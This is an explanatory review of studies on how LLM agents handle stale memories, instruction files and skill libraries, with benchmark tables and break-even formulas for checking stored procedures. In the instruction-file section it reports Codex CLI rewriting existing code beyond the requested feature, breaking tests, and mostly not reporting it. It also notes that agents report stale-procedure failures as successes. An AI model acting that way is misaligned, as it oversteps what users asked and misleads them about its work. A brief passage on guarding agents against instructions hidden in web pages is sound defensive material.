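If the evidence reached the model, the tester can check whether an outdated item next to it caused the failure. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* tested this by replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete one. Each of its 74 questions came with numbered statements, and the prompt said that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. For example, one statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a higher-numbered one named Thomas Kyd, so Kyd counted as the correct answer.

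With the obsolete statement present, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The current statement was present in both conditions, so missing evidence can't explain the errors. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

An operator who mistakes this for a retrieval problem might make it worse. In a related test, the researchers used a keyword search to select statements from a longer history. When they raised the search's limit from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the search found the current statement for all 100 questions at both limits.

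Beaumarchais did write the play, and many of the other obsolete statements also agree with what a model learned in training. This knowledge can't be the only cause of the errors, because the models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the obsolete statement was absent. But it may have made the obsolete statement more convincing, and a test with invented names would avoid this problem. The models also returned only a short answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they overlooked the numbering or disregarded it.

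Asking a model about the change separately can help show whether it missed the change or noticed and ignored it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an outdated note that placed it in Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the plain note, but it always followed a version made to look as current as possible, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry. When asked about the dates separately, the larger models read them correctly. They had relied on the dates, so training them to read dates better would not have helped.

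### Asking about a change and watching for its effects

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, compared what systems recognise when asked with what they do when nobody asks. Their benchmark contains 400 scenarios in which a later event makes a memory invalid without contradicting it. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The researchers buried the two conversations among unrelated ones, with up to 150,000 tokens in total, and probed each scenario in three separate calls:

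- **A direct question** asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- **A false premise** takes the old fact for granted, as in a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- **A planning request** mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

In half of the scenarios, both conversations concern the same fact, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half, the new event affects the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg affects cycling. The table lists the share of correct responses for the same-fact scenarios first, then for the indirect ones.

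| System | Direct question | False premise | Planning request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing system, although newer models may do better. In the same-fact scenarios, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 71% of the planning requests, so in at least 21% of these scenarios it could recognise the change when asked but didn't apply it when planning. A correct answer to a direct question shows that the model can find the change when someone points to the old fact, but the model may still not have noticed the change while making the plan.

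A wrong answer to a direct question also doesn't show whether the agent missed the change or noticed and ignored it. GPT-5.4 correctly handled 17% of the planning requests in the indirect scenarios but 9% of the direct questions, possibly because a direct question names the old fact and so draws attention to it. In LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories, the old fact came first in the search results for 88% of direct questions and 26% of planning requests.

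The false-premise scores are the lowest but also the hardest to interpret. A user who asks for a bicycle maintenance plan because they ride every day has mentioned riding more recently than the injury, so an assistant that goes along with this may be trusting the user's latest statement. Some of the indirect scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, which is supposed to show that the user has moved but could equally well be explained by a holiday.

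Chao and colleagues also recorded what LightMem retrieved, so we can separate failures where the model lacked the new fact from failures where it had the fact but didn't use it. For planning requests, LightMem retrieved the new fact in 67.8% of cases, and the model still failed in 78.6% of those, or about 53% of all planning requests (0.678 × 0.786). The model failed 84.5% of planning requests overall, so it had the new fact in roughly five out of eight failures. Perfect retrieval could fix at most the remaining failures, and only if the model used the fact. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the proportions may differ for other models, but an operator can do the same calculation from any agent's logs.

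The researchers also built a memory system, CupMem. When new information arrives, it immediately decides whether old entries still hold. Using GPT-4o-mini, CupMem scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. In the same-fact scenarios, it answered 91% of direct questions correctly but only 32% of planning requests. A system can therefore mark a memory as outdated and still fail to use the new fact in a plan.

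### Ignoring useful information without an outdated rival

Agents sometimes ignore evidence even when no old procedure competes with it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them, such as in a file named `solution.sh` in the working folder. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution's name in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw in 97.5% of runs a help page describing a command that returns the complete solution, but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs.

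Another model then read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting of the solution. On Terminal-Bench, in the runs where gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution, it never mentioned it in 50% and mentioned it without following it up in 45%. In about 5%, it said it preferred to solve the task itself, but it never wrote that the solution might be a trap.

To test whether the agent was failing to recognize the file's relevance, the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b when it first saw the file and asked, without naming the file, whether anything it had observed could be relevant. The share of runs in which the agent used the file rose from 37% to 53%, and task success rose from 56% to 60%. When the prompt told the agent to find and run the file, it used the file in 95% of runs and completed the task in 82%. In the runs where the neutral question helped, the agent had probably missed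 the file's relevance. But if the agent saw the file as often as before, it still ignored the file after the question in about a third of the runs in which it saw it.

An agent might reasonably ignore a ready-made answer because it thinks its job is to solve the task rather than copy a solution, without having to write that down. It can also succeed by its own method, whereas an agent that ignores a renamed field will fail. The study still gives a reason to include agents without experience in the diagnosis. If they overlook the new field name as often as experienced agents do, the stored procedure isn't the cause.

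### Noticing a conflict and following the old file

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what agents do when the instruction file prescribes one convention and all the existing code follows another. They built 40 small Python projects with such conflicts. In one, the file required `print` for progress messages, while the code used `logging`. Other conflicts concerned how to store amounts of money or signal errors. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, each also tested with the file's and code's choices swapped, so a model's general preference for `logging` could not explain the results.

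Claude Code (running on Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running on GPT-6 Sol) added a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%.

In half of the 320 runs, the researchers told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. They added this instruction as one sentence in the user's instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects.

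| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Final replies that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Claude Code is a clear case of an agent that recognises a conflict but still follows the outdated source. It may have noticed some conflicts only while writing its final reply, after it had written the code, but even then it left the code unchanged. It already named the conflict in nearly every run without the sentence, so the sentence must have changed which source it followed, rather than mainly helping it notice more conflicts.

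The result for Codex CLI is harder to interpret. It didn't mention the conflict in 78 runs, but an agent's silence is weak evidence that it missed something. In 20 runs Codex CLI rewrote existing modules to match the file, so it must have noticed the difference, but it reported this in at most two of them. The sentence also combined a rule of precedence with a request to report conflicts, and Codex CLI began to do both. Testing each half separately would show whether the request to report was enough to make it compare the file with the code.

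The timing of a problem can also affect whether an agent reports it. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, when the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually met the missing test folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 final replies. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet met the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20. A tester should therefore search the whole run, not just the final reply, for signs that the agent noticed the problem.

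Xu and Wu attribute the file's influence to how it reaches the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. This explanation is plausible and fits the sentence's effect, but the sentence was an explicit rule about this conflict and might have worked for other reasons too. A more direct test would deliver the same convention once as an instruction and once as tool output.

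### Deciding which source should win

The agents in this experiment may have been right to follow the file. A team that has just decided to replace `print` with `logging` might update the instruction file first and the code over several months. During that time, the file is current and most of the code is outdated. *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code* (Brown, 2026) quotes this objection from the writer Andreas Rau. Brown's company is building a tool that records such decisions, so he has an interest in the problem, but the objection is sound. Xu and Wu tested only projects where they considered the file outdated. In a half-finished migration, an agent given their sentence would probably bring back the old convention.

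By default, Claude Code follows a written instruction and reports that the code differs, which is what many employers would want from a new employee. Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to defend. The user had asked for a new feature, and the agent removed a median of 198 lines of existing code. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

Anthropic's documentation calls instruction files "context, not enforced configuration", warning users that Claude may not always follow them. But according to Xu and Wu, Claude Code presents the files to the model as instructions it must follow exactly, and the documentation doesn't cover conflicts between a file and the code.

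The same doubt affects the meeting-room experiment. Hu and Ramachandran count the calendar entry as correct even when the note has a later date. But if someone moved the meeting after the calendar was last updated, the note would be right.

Before calling such a choice an error, a tester has to establish which source has authority and make sure the agent can find this out. One way is to build two versions of a project with the same code and instruction file, and add a different dated team decision to each. In the first version, the team has finished moving to `logging` but forgotten to update the file, which still requires `print`. In the second, the team has decided to return to `print` but has so far changed only the file. An agent that follows the recorded decision will write `logging` in the first project and `print` in the second, while an agent that always follows the file, or always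 follows the code, will get one of them wrong. If no decision is recorded, the tester should give credit for asking the user, or for following the instruction and reporting the conflict.

Some outdated instructions can't work, whichever source has authority. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, for example, a file names a test folder that no longer exists. A tester who starts with such cases can find out whether an agent notices and uses evidence without first deciding which source the agent should obey.

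## Deciding when to check a stored procedure, and how

An operator has to decide how often an agent should check a stored procedure, because each check reduces what the procedure saves. The agent can use the procedure without checking it, use it and check it, or ignore it and work out the task from scratch.

### When trusting a procedure beats ignoring it

The earlier rough estimate of when experience is worth keeping is one case of a general rule. The rule is simple arithmetic on published success rates, and no study has tested it. Let v be the agent's success rate with a valid procedure, o its rate with an outdated one, n its rate with none, and p the probability that the procedure is outdated. An agent that trusts the procedure succeeds at the rate

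$$(1-p)v + po = v - p(v-o)$$

An agent that ignores it succeeds at the rate n, so trusting is better when

$$p < \frac{v-n}{v-o}$$

The numerator is what a valid procedure adds, and the denominator is what the agent loses when the procedure becomes outdated. With incomplete documentation, Xu and colleagues found rates of v = 1.00, o = 0.23 and n = 0.63, which give the earlier limit of 0.37/0.77, or about 48%.

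That figure is an average over six models, and the limit varies widely among them. Muse-Glimmer-30B succeeded in 43% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 2% with outdated experience, so its limit is 58%. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 85% without experience and 40% with outdated experience, so its limit is 25%. Qwen3.8-Flash has a limit of zero because it succeeded in every task without experience, so a procedure can save it time but can't raise its success rate. Operators should measure the three success rates on their own agent before relying on any published limit.

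### Estimating the chance of a change

Operators rarely know p, but they may know roughly how often a service changes. If a change that breaks the procedure has a probability r of happening on any given day, the chance that the procedure is outdated after t days is

$$p = 1-(1-r)^t$$

If a service has a 1% chance of changing each day, the chance that it has changed after 30 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The agent should still prefer trusting the procedure to ignoring it at that point, because the chance of a change passes the 48% limit only after about 65 days. When complete documentation explains what a number means, the lower limit of 21% applies, and the chance of a change reaches it after about 23 days.

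The rate should count only changes that affect the procedure, so a procedure with more assumptions becomes outdated sooner. If each of ten assumptions has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that at least one fails that day is about 1%.

Such rates are hard to estimate precisely. Suppose a changelog lists three breaking changes in the last 300 days. The best estimate is 1% a day, but if the changes came at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The chance that the procedure is outdated after 30 days could then be anywhere from 6% to 58%, a range that includes the 48% limit.

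The count of days starts from the last time someone confirmed that the procedure worked. The agent's own report of success doesn't restart the count, because agents also report most of these failures as successes.

### The price of a check, and of a failure nobody notices

Now suppose the agent can check. If the procedure is valid, the check leaves the success rate at v, and if it is outdated, the check raises the rate from o to k. Count a completed task as worth 1, the check as costing c, and a failure that nobody notices as costing L on top of the lost task. A check prevents a failure with probability p(k − o), so it pays for itself when

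$$p\,(k-o)(1+L) > c$$

Xu and colleagues found that an instruction to read back the result raised success with outdated experience from 23% to 69% when documentation was incomplete, so k − o is 0.46. If a check reduces the value of a task by 2% and unnoticed failures do no further damage, checking is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.02/0.46, or about 4%. At a change rate of 1% a day, p passes that threshold on the fifth day. If an unnoticed failure does further damage equal to four times the value of a task, the threshold drops below 1%, and the agent should check whenever a day has passed.

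The table gives expected success for a service that changes at 1% a day. It assumes that reading back never lowers success when the procedure is valid. This is likely, but the experiment didn't test it with incomplete documentation.

| Days since the last confirmed success | Chance that the procedure is outdated | Trust | Use and read back | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 96% | 98% | 63% |
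| 30 | 26% | 80% | 92% | 63% |
| 65 | 48% | 63% | 85% | 63% |
| 120 | 70% | 46% | 78% | 63% |

With these numbers, following the procedure and reading back the result is better than ignoring the procedure, however old it is. Even when the procedure is certainly outdated, the agent succeeds more often with it and a read-back than with no procedure. This wouldn't hold for an agent like Qwen3.8-Flash, which does well without a procedure.

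The loss L affects whether to check a procedure, but it cancels out of the choice between trusting and ignoring the procedure if failures go unnoticed both with and without it. If failures without the procedure are easier to notice, the 48% limit understates the case for ignoring it.

The calculation includes success but not the time that a valid procedure saves. It also assumes a constant rate of change, although many services change in releases, so a procedure may work for months and then suddenly fail. Finally, it treats each task separately, but a check that leads the agent to correct an outdated procedure protects every later use of it. If one check covers 20 uses, the checking needed per use falls to a twentieth, and so does the threshold for checking.

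### Minton's utility problem

Artificial intelligence researchers faced a related problem in the 1980s. PRODIGY, a planning program, searched for a sequence of steps that would reach a goal. It learned control rules from solved problems, which told it which branches of the search to try or skip. A rule could save a lot of searching, but PRODIGY first had to test whether it applied. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the resulting condition: the total benefit of using a rule must exceed the total cost of testing for it. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, described a version of PRODIGY that estimates both for the rules it learns. In symbols, the value of a rule is

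$$U = fs - m$$

where s is the average saving when the rule applies, f is how often it applies, and m is the average cost of matching it against the current situation. Researchers call it the utility problem when knowledge that a program learned to improve its performance makes the performance worse.

In *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, Francis and Ram (1994) worked out when saved rules slow a program down. Suppose a program examines 1,000 states to solve a problem without rules and 100 with them, and looking up the possible moves takes one unit of time per state. The rules save 900 units. But the program has to match its whole rule library at each of the 100 states, so the rules help only if matching takes less than 9 units per state. On an ordinary computer, matching time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules, while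 the rules can never save more time than the original search took. A library that keeps growing will therefore eventually slow the program down.

Francis and Ram found that case-based reasoners, which retrieve one old solution at the start and adapt it, can handle much larger libraries. With the same saving, such a program could use up to 900 units on its single retrieval. An agent that opens one skill per task is similar, while notes that stay in its context add processing to every step.

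The value of a rule also depends on the program that uses it. *COMPOSER*, a later paper on planning, defines a rule's utility as the change it makes to a particular planner, so the same rule can help one planner and not another. Qwen3.8-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B differ in which rules help them.

Minton's formula has no term for a rule that used to be right. One way to add it is to let ℓ be the loss when the agent uses an outdated procedure:

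$$U = f\,[(1-p)s - p\ell] - m$$

A hypothetical skill saves ten minutes when it applies, which is in one task in 20, and takes 0.2 minutes to consider in every task. While it is current, it saves a net 0.05 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.3 minutes per task. After 30 days at a change rate of 1% a day, it has about a 74% chance of still being correct. If each failure takes 20 minutes to repair, the expected saving falls to 0.05 × (7.4 − 5.2) = 0.11 minutes per task. This is less than the 0.2 minutes spent considering the skill, so keeping it now wastes time on average, even though it is probably still correct.

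### Telling the agent to look before it acts

In the calendar example, the agent has several chances to learn about the new field name before it writes. Xu and colleagues tested different ways of prompting agents to use one of these chances. The table shows how often agents with outdated experience in the conversation succeeded in the final task, and how many model calls they needed on average. Agents with valid experience and no added prompting always succeeded and needed about three calls.

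| What the researchers added | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46%, 4.0 calls | 23%, 4.8 calls |
| Version number and update notice | 50%, 3.9 calls | not tested |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54%, 3.5 calls | not tested |
| Documentation in the tool description | 55%, 3.6 calls | not tested |
| Documentation beside the request | 99%, 2.9 calls | not tested |
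| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29%, 4.0 calls | not tested |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99%, 3.7 calls | 25%, 5.1 calls |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91%, 6.5 calls | 69%, 10.6 calls |
| Service returns the stored object | 79%, 4.6 calls | not tested |

The update notice gave the new version number and date and referred the agent to the documentation, but didn't describe what had changed. Only 7% of agents searched the documentation before their first write. The notice may also have been in a bad place. The researchers put it in the tool descriptions, where even the full documentation raised success to only 55%. They didn't test a notice beside the request, so the result doesn't show that announcements in general are useless. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, adding a warning about the exact change to the task instruction recovered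 most of the lost success.

Documentation placed next to the request worked much better than the same text in the system prompt, so a harness developer should attach current documentation to the request it concerns, at least if the documentation is short.

When the instruction to read the documentation first was in the system prompt, 96% of first writes followed the old version, compared with 80% when the researchers added nothing. The instruction was also there during the earlier task, when 98% of agents obeyed it, but only 4% did so in the final task. Agents apparently treated the earlier lookup as good enough. One model wrote that it could search again but already knew the format from its previous search. The old documentation was also in the conversation by then.

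Placing the same sentence beside the request made every agent search, and success rose to 99%. When their experience was still valid, agents already succeeded every time without the instruction. Adding it raised model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and increased the text they had to read by 40%.

With incomplete documentation, every agent again followed the instruction, but the success rate rose only from 23% to 25%. The documentation gave just the range of each number, so nothing in it contradicted an agent that remembered 1 as the highest priority, and the agent might even take it as confirmation.

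The researchers also tried two additions to memory files, using tasks that agents could complete only with their notes. With outdated notes alone, the success rate was 72%. Labelling the notes with the service version they came from raised it to 77%, and placing the current documentation next to them raised it to 89%. The label also increased the share of agents that searched the documentation first, from 24% to 44%, though most still didn't.

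### Checking the stored result

A read-back works even when the documentation is incomplete, because it shows what the service did with the request. If an agent writes priority 1 on the changed task list and reads back "Low" when the user asked for the highest priority, it can try another number. When told to check, all agents read back their result, and 90% wrote at least twice. They often had to find the right value by trial and error, which helps to explain the 10.6 calls. Even with the instruction, Muse-Glimmer-30B got the right result in only 21% of tasks, while the other five models did so in 67% to 96%.

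Xu and colleagues say that reading back more than doubles the number of model calls, but they compare agents repairing an outdated call with agents whose experience was valid, so the figure covers the repair as well as the check. They didn't measure how many calls the instruction adds when nothing has changed. That number should be lower, since the agent has nothing to fix. When experience was outdated, agents given the instruction used more calls per attempt but fewer per successful task, calculated by dividing calls by the success rate: about 15 instead of 21 with incomplete documentation, and about 7 instead of 9 with complete documentation.

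The instruction to read back the result of a write worked even in the system prompt, where the instruction to read the documentation failed. A plausible reason is that the earlier conversation seems to show which field to use, but can't contain the result of a write the agent has just made.

This remedy depends on two conditions. First, the service's response must show what the stored value means. The services in the experiment returned values in plain words, but a service that returned only the number 1 would give the agent no sign that 1 now means the lowest priority. Second, the agent must be able to undo the action. It can correct an event without participants, but it can't take back an email or a payment, so it needs to check those before it acts, for example by inspecting a draft.

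A service can save the agent the extra step by returning the stored object after every write. In the calendar example, the reply would then include an empty list of participants. This raised success to 79%, from 45% in a fresh run of the baseline. It added no calls when the experience was valid, with agents using 2.7 on average. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the returned object showed the wrong state and the agent didn't correct it. Results also differed widely between models, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeding in 98% of tasks and MiniMax-M3 in 43%.

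Xu and colleagues also suggest having services reject fields they don't know, but they didn't test this. The policy prompt tells an agent to switch tools after a failure, so an agent following it could respond to the resulting error. The agent would still not notice a reversed priority scale.

### Which memories an agent chooses to check

An agent can easily read back one event it has just created, but an agent that inherits many notes from earlier sessions can't trace them all to their sources, so it has to choose which to trace. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested how well agents make this choice.

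The agent works for a fictional software company and receives six one-line memories. One is a recommendation not to repeat a price promotion, because an earlier one brought in new customers but hurt renewals. On day 76, the agent may request the original records behind two of the memories from an archive, and it names the action it intends to take. On day 79, a competitor cuts prices again, which makes a promotion more tempting, and the agent makes its final decision.

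In half of the runs, a newer record from day 68 withdraws the warning, but the warning stays in the memory. Any agent that asks the archive about that memory gets both the old record and the newer one, so an agent can miss the correction only if it uses both of its checks on something else.

In the main experiment, with six Claude and GPT models, agents checked the memory containing the warning in 20% of runs. Choosing two memories at random would have included it in 33%. When Nakayashiki removed the warning but left the good news about the promotion, agents checked the same memory in 67% of runs. Agents seem to treat a memory that states a firm limit as settled, so they question it less.

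The agents tended to check the memories that supported their current plan. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the in-product messages for new customers. It requested the records behind two memories, one about those messages and one about onboarding, but did not check the promotion.

When the warning was outdated, 77% of agents followed it anyway. All 32 agents that had checked the warning followed the newer record, so they could use the correction once they saw it. Only 2 of the 118 that had not checked made the choice that the newer record supported.

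Nakayashiki then reassigned one of the two checks to the warning, without increasing the total. The share of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 23% to 97%. When there was no newer record and the warning was still valid, the same reassignment changed decisions by less than one percentage point. The effect therefore depended on the record's content, not just on the agent receiving it. In a later run with ten other models, the share rose from 37% to 99%.

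This reassignment measures the lost opportunity, but an operator couldn't deploy it, because it relied on Nakayashiki knowing which memory was outdated. The gain also depended on what each model would have checked without it. On its own, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the warning in 76% of runs, and it gained 16 points from the reassignment. Claude Opus 5 never checked the warning on its own and gained 88 points.

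The agents' choices about what to check made some sense. In the runs with an outdated warning, none of them intended to run a promotion on day 76, so they checked the memories behind their actual plan. The problem came when the situation changed and they couldn't check again. An agent that got a new check whenever its plan changed might do much better, but the experiment didn't test this.

The break-even rule suggests ranking checks by the chance that the memory is outdated, times the chance that a correction would change the decision, times what is at stake. A memory's age affects only the first of these, which may be why showing agents the date of each memory's latest source record didn't measurably help. Three memories had newer records, and agents couldn't tell from the dates which of the changes mattered. Showing the dates changed how often agents checked the warning by an estimated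 −4 points (interval −11 to +3), so a small benefit is still possible.

Nakayashiki did improve the results by adding one sentence that told agents to prefer memories stating a limit on one of the actions they could take. In a store with three such memories, agents allowed two checks reached the outdated one in 99.7% of runs, and all 150 decisions agreed with the current record, compared with 16 of 150 without the sentence. A sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

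The first result is probably weaker than it looks. An agent that checked two of the three limits at random would find the outdated one in two thirds of runs. With a single check, the sentence raised the rate from 0.3% to 44%, not far above the 33% expected from a random choice. The outdated limit also happened to concern the most tempting action. If a limit on another action had been outdated, the same sentence might have led agents to check limits that were still valid.

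Allowing agents more checks solved most of the problem without any instruction. The share of agents that checked the warning rose from 5% with one check to 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. Before writing a rule about what to check, an operator should find out whether the agent can be allowed a few more checks. All these results come from one author's invented scenarios with six memories each, so they don't show how often inherited warnings become outdated in real companies.

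### Filtering a map before the agent uses it

When a harness already has the current state of the environment, it can compare every memory with that state and hide the outdated ones. Sun and Zhang tried this with agents that were crossing a frozen lake and had a partly outdated memory of which squares were safe and which were dangerous. Their filter gives a language model the current grid and ten memory entries at a time. The model marks the outdated entries, and the harness removes them before the navigating agent sees the memory.

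With this filter, GPT-4o's death rate was 32%, compared with 66% when the model checked all 64 entries in a single query. Smaller batches seem to help, at least for this older model. Checking one entry at a time would have been slightly more accurate but taken about nine times as many calls.

The filter needs to be compared with having no memory, and it is less impressive in that comparison. The table shows the results when clusters of squares had changed before the crossing.

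| Model | Deaths with outdated memory | Deaths with filtered memory | Deaths with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 31% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 22% | 10% | 2% |

Every model was at least as safe without any memory. GPT-4o reached the goal slightly more often with the filtered memory (33% of runs compared with 29%), but Claude reached it less often (50% compared with 54%). The agents could see the whole current grid, so even a correct memory could add little. In the break-even rule, v − n was close to zero, and ignoring the memory was the best policy from the start. A filter makes more sense when the memory also holds something the agent can't see.

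Better detection wouldn't have prevented the remaining GPT-4o failures. When Sun and Zhang replaced the filter's judgments with the correct answers, success didn't measurably improve. In some runs, the filter had removed the false entry and the agent still stepped into the hole shown on the current grid. Agents with unfiltered memory failed differently, walking into a hole after about eight steps on average, while successful crossings took over 14. This fits with agents confidently following a false path.

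Sun and Zhang also changed squares during the crossing and ran the filter again after each change. GPT-4o's death rate was 28%, compared with 51% when it checked its memory only at the start. GLM-5.1, however, did slightly better in this condition with the unfiltered memory. The program that ran the experiment knew when a change had happened and could start a new check. But nothing would trigger a check after a silent change, so a harness would need to check on a schedule or before each risky step.

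The filter also depends on how well the model can read the current state. Sun and Zhang scored detection with F1, which penalizes both missed outdated entries and false alarms, with a perfect score of 1. When the grid was given as text, the four models scored above 0.88 on average. When it was a picture, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.89, but GPT-4o's score fell by 0.60 and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.07. GLM-5.1 marked 5.0% of "safe" entries as outdated when the square was safe and 4.5% when it was a deadly hole, so its judgments hardly depended on the picture. It still gave fluent reasons and never expressed doubt.

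In a small test of crossings with pictures, filtering brought no consistent benefit. An operator can find this problem before deployment by planting a few false entries in the memory, then counting how many of them the check catches and how many true entries it removes.

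## Finding and repairing outdated procedures in a library

Reading back a result protects the current task, but the outdated skill stays in the library, where the next agent will load it. To fix the problem for all later users, an operator has to record what each skill depends on, watch those dependencies, mark the skills that a change affects, repair or retire them, and test the result. Checking that the files still load isn't enough. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, notes that a skill can stay syntactically valid while becoming wrong in operation. For example, a script that sends `attendees` still runs after the rename.

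### Recording what a skill depends on

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, describe SkillGuard, a program that reads a skill document and lists the conditions the skill needs. They call these conditions contracts and store each one as a record with four parts:

$$c = (t, r, v, e)$$

Here t is the type of condition, such as a package version or an API path, v is its value, and e is the passage of the document that contains the value. The role r is either operational or incidental. A value is operational if the skill needs it to work correctly, like the version number in an installation command. The same number in a comment is incidental, because the skill works just as well if the number changes.

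SkillGuard builds the records in two passes. First, fixed search patterns find 15 kinds of explicit mentions, including web addresses, version numbers and environment variables. A language model then assigns the roles and adds conditions that patterns can't capture, such as the expected format of a reply. Most skills yield 15 to 40 records.

Suppose the calendar skill reads: "Install `calclient` 2.3. Send the event to `/v1/events`, with the participants in `attendees` and the start time written as `2026-05-04T10:00`. An early draft of this skill used `calclient` 2.1." SkillGuard should produce records like these:

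| Type | Role | Value | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package version | Operational | `calclient` 2.3 | The installation instruction |
| API path | Operational | `/v1/events` | The instruction to send the event |
| Field name | Operational | `attendees` | The instruction about participants |
| Package version | Incidental | `calclient` 2.1 | The remark about the early draft |

### Matching a change to a skill

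SkillGuard also describes each known change as a record with a type, an old value, a new value and a source. For the rename, the type is a schema change (a change in the data format), the old value is `attendees`, the new value is `guests` and the source is the service's changelog.

SkillGuard marks a skill if one of its operational records has a compatible type and a value similar to the old value of the change. Two values count as similar if one contains the other or if they share at least two meaningful words, though for some types one shared word is enough. The rename matches the third record exactly, so SkillGuard marks the skill and points to the passage about participants. If the publisher withdraws version 2.1 of the package, SkillGuard does nothing, because the only record with that version is incidental.

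The skill also depends on an unstated condition. Its start time has no time zone, and the service reads it as the user's local time. If the service begins to read such times as UTC, a meeting planned for 10:00 in New York will appear at 6:00. The skill contains no text about time zones for the search patterns to match, so the language model would have to guess that the time zone matters. Even a correct guess might not help, because when nobody supplies a list of changes, SkillGuard consults package registries, the responses of web addresses and common conventions, none of which shows how a calendar service interprets a time.

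A change can also affect a skill through another skill that it uses. *SkillOps* (2026) therefore supplements its contract records with a graph of how skills are related. It uses fixed rules to check the library for faults, with almost no calls to a language model. On ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text, it completed 79.5% of tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting outdated skills.

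### How many outdated skills SkillGuard finds

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, a collection of 880 cases built from agent skills. In 281 cases, a change makes the skill outdated. A language model proposed 174 of these changes, and the researchers took the other 107 from real registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 are controls, in which nothing changes, only the formatting changes, or a value changes without affecting how the skill works.

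SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls. With Qwen3.6-Plus as its language model, it found 32 of the 42 outdated skills, or 76%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 88%. With other models it found between 24% and 62%, so an operator using a different model can't assume it will find 76%. SkillGuard found all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers but only three of five schema changes, which is the kind of change the calendar rename was.

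The paper compares this with a tool that checks every address and version number in a document, whatever its role. It reports that the tool raised false alarms in 40% of cases and that 60% of its alarms were correct. These two figures can't both come from a test on the same 599 controls. False alarms on 40% of them would be about 240, so the tool would need about 360 correct alarms, but the benchmark has only 281 outdated cases. The comparison makes it plausible that separating the two roles helps, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

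A scan of 49 real skills gives a better idea of what an operator can expect. Before running SkillGuard, the researchers had established that 22 of the skills were outdated. SkillGuard marked 14 skills, 12 of them correctly. It missed the other 10 outdated skills, which made up 29% of the 35 it left unmarked. Since 45% of all the skills were outdated, an unmarked skill is only somewhat safer than one picked at random.

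Fan and colleagues later concluded that the two apparent false alarms were also real changes. One was a moved documentation page, which they also give as an example of a change that may be harmless. They still use the more cautious figure of 86% correct alarms as their main result.

Broader search patterns would probably find more. When the researchers increased the pattern types from 7 to 15, the patterns alone could catch 78% of real changes, up from 45%, with no additional false alarms. Running each skill in a full copy of its environment is more thorough, but Fan and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because few operators have such a copy. Even that would reveal the time-zone error only if the test compared the stored time with the intended one.

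### Repairing the marked passage

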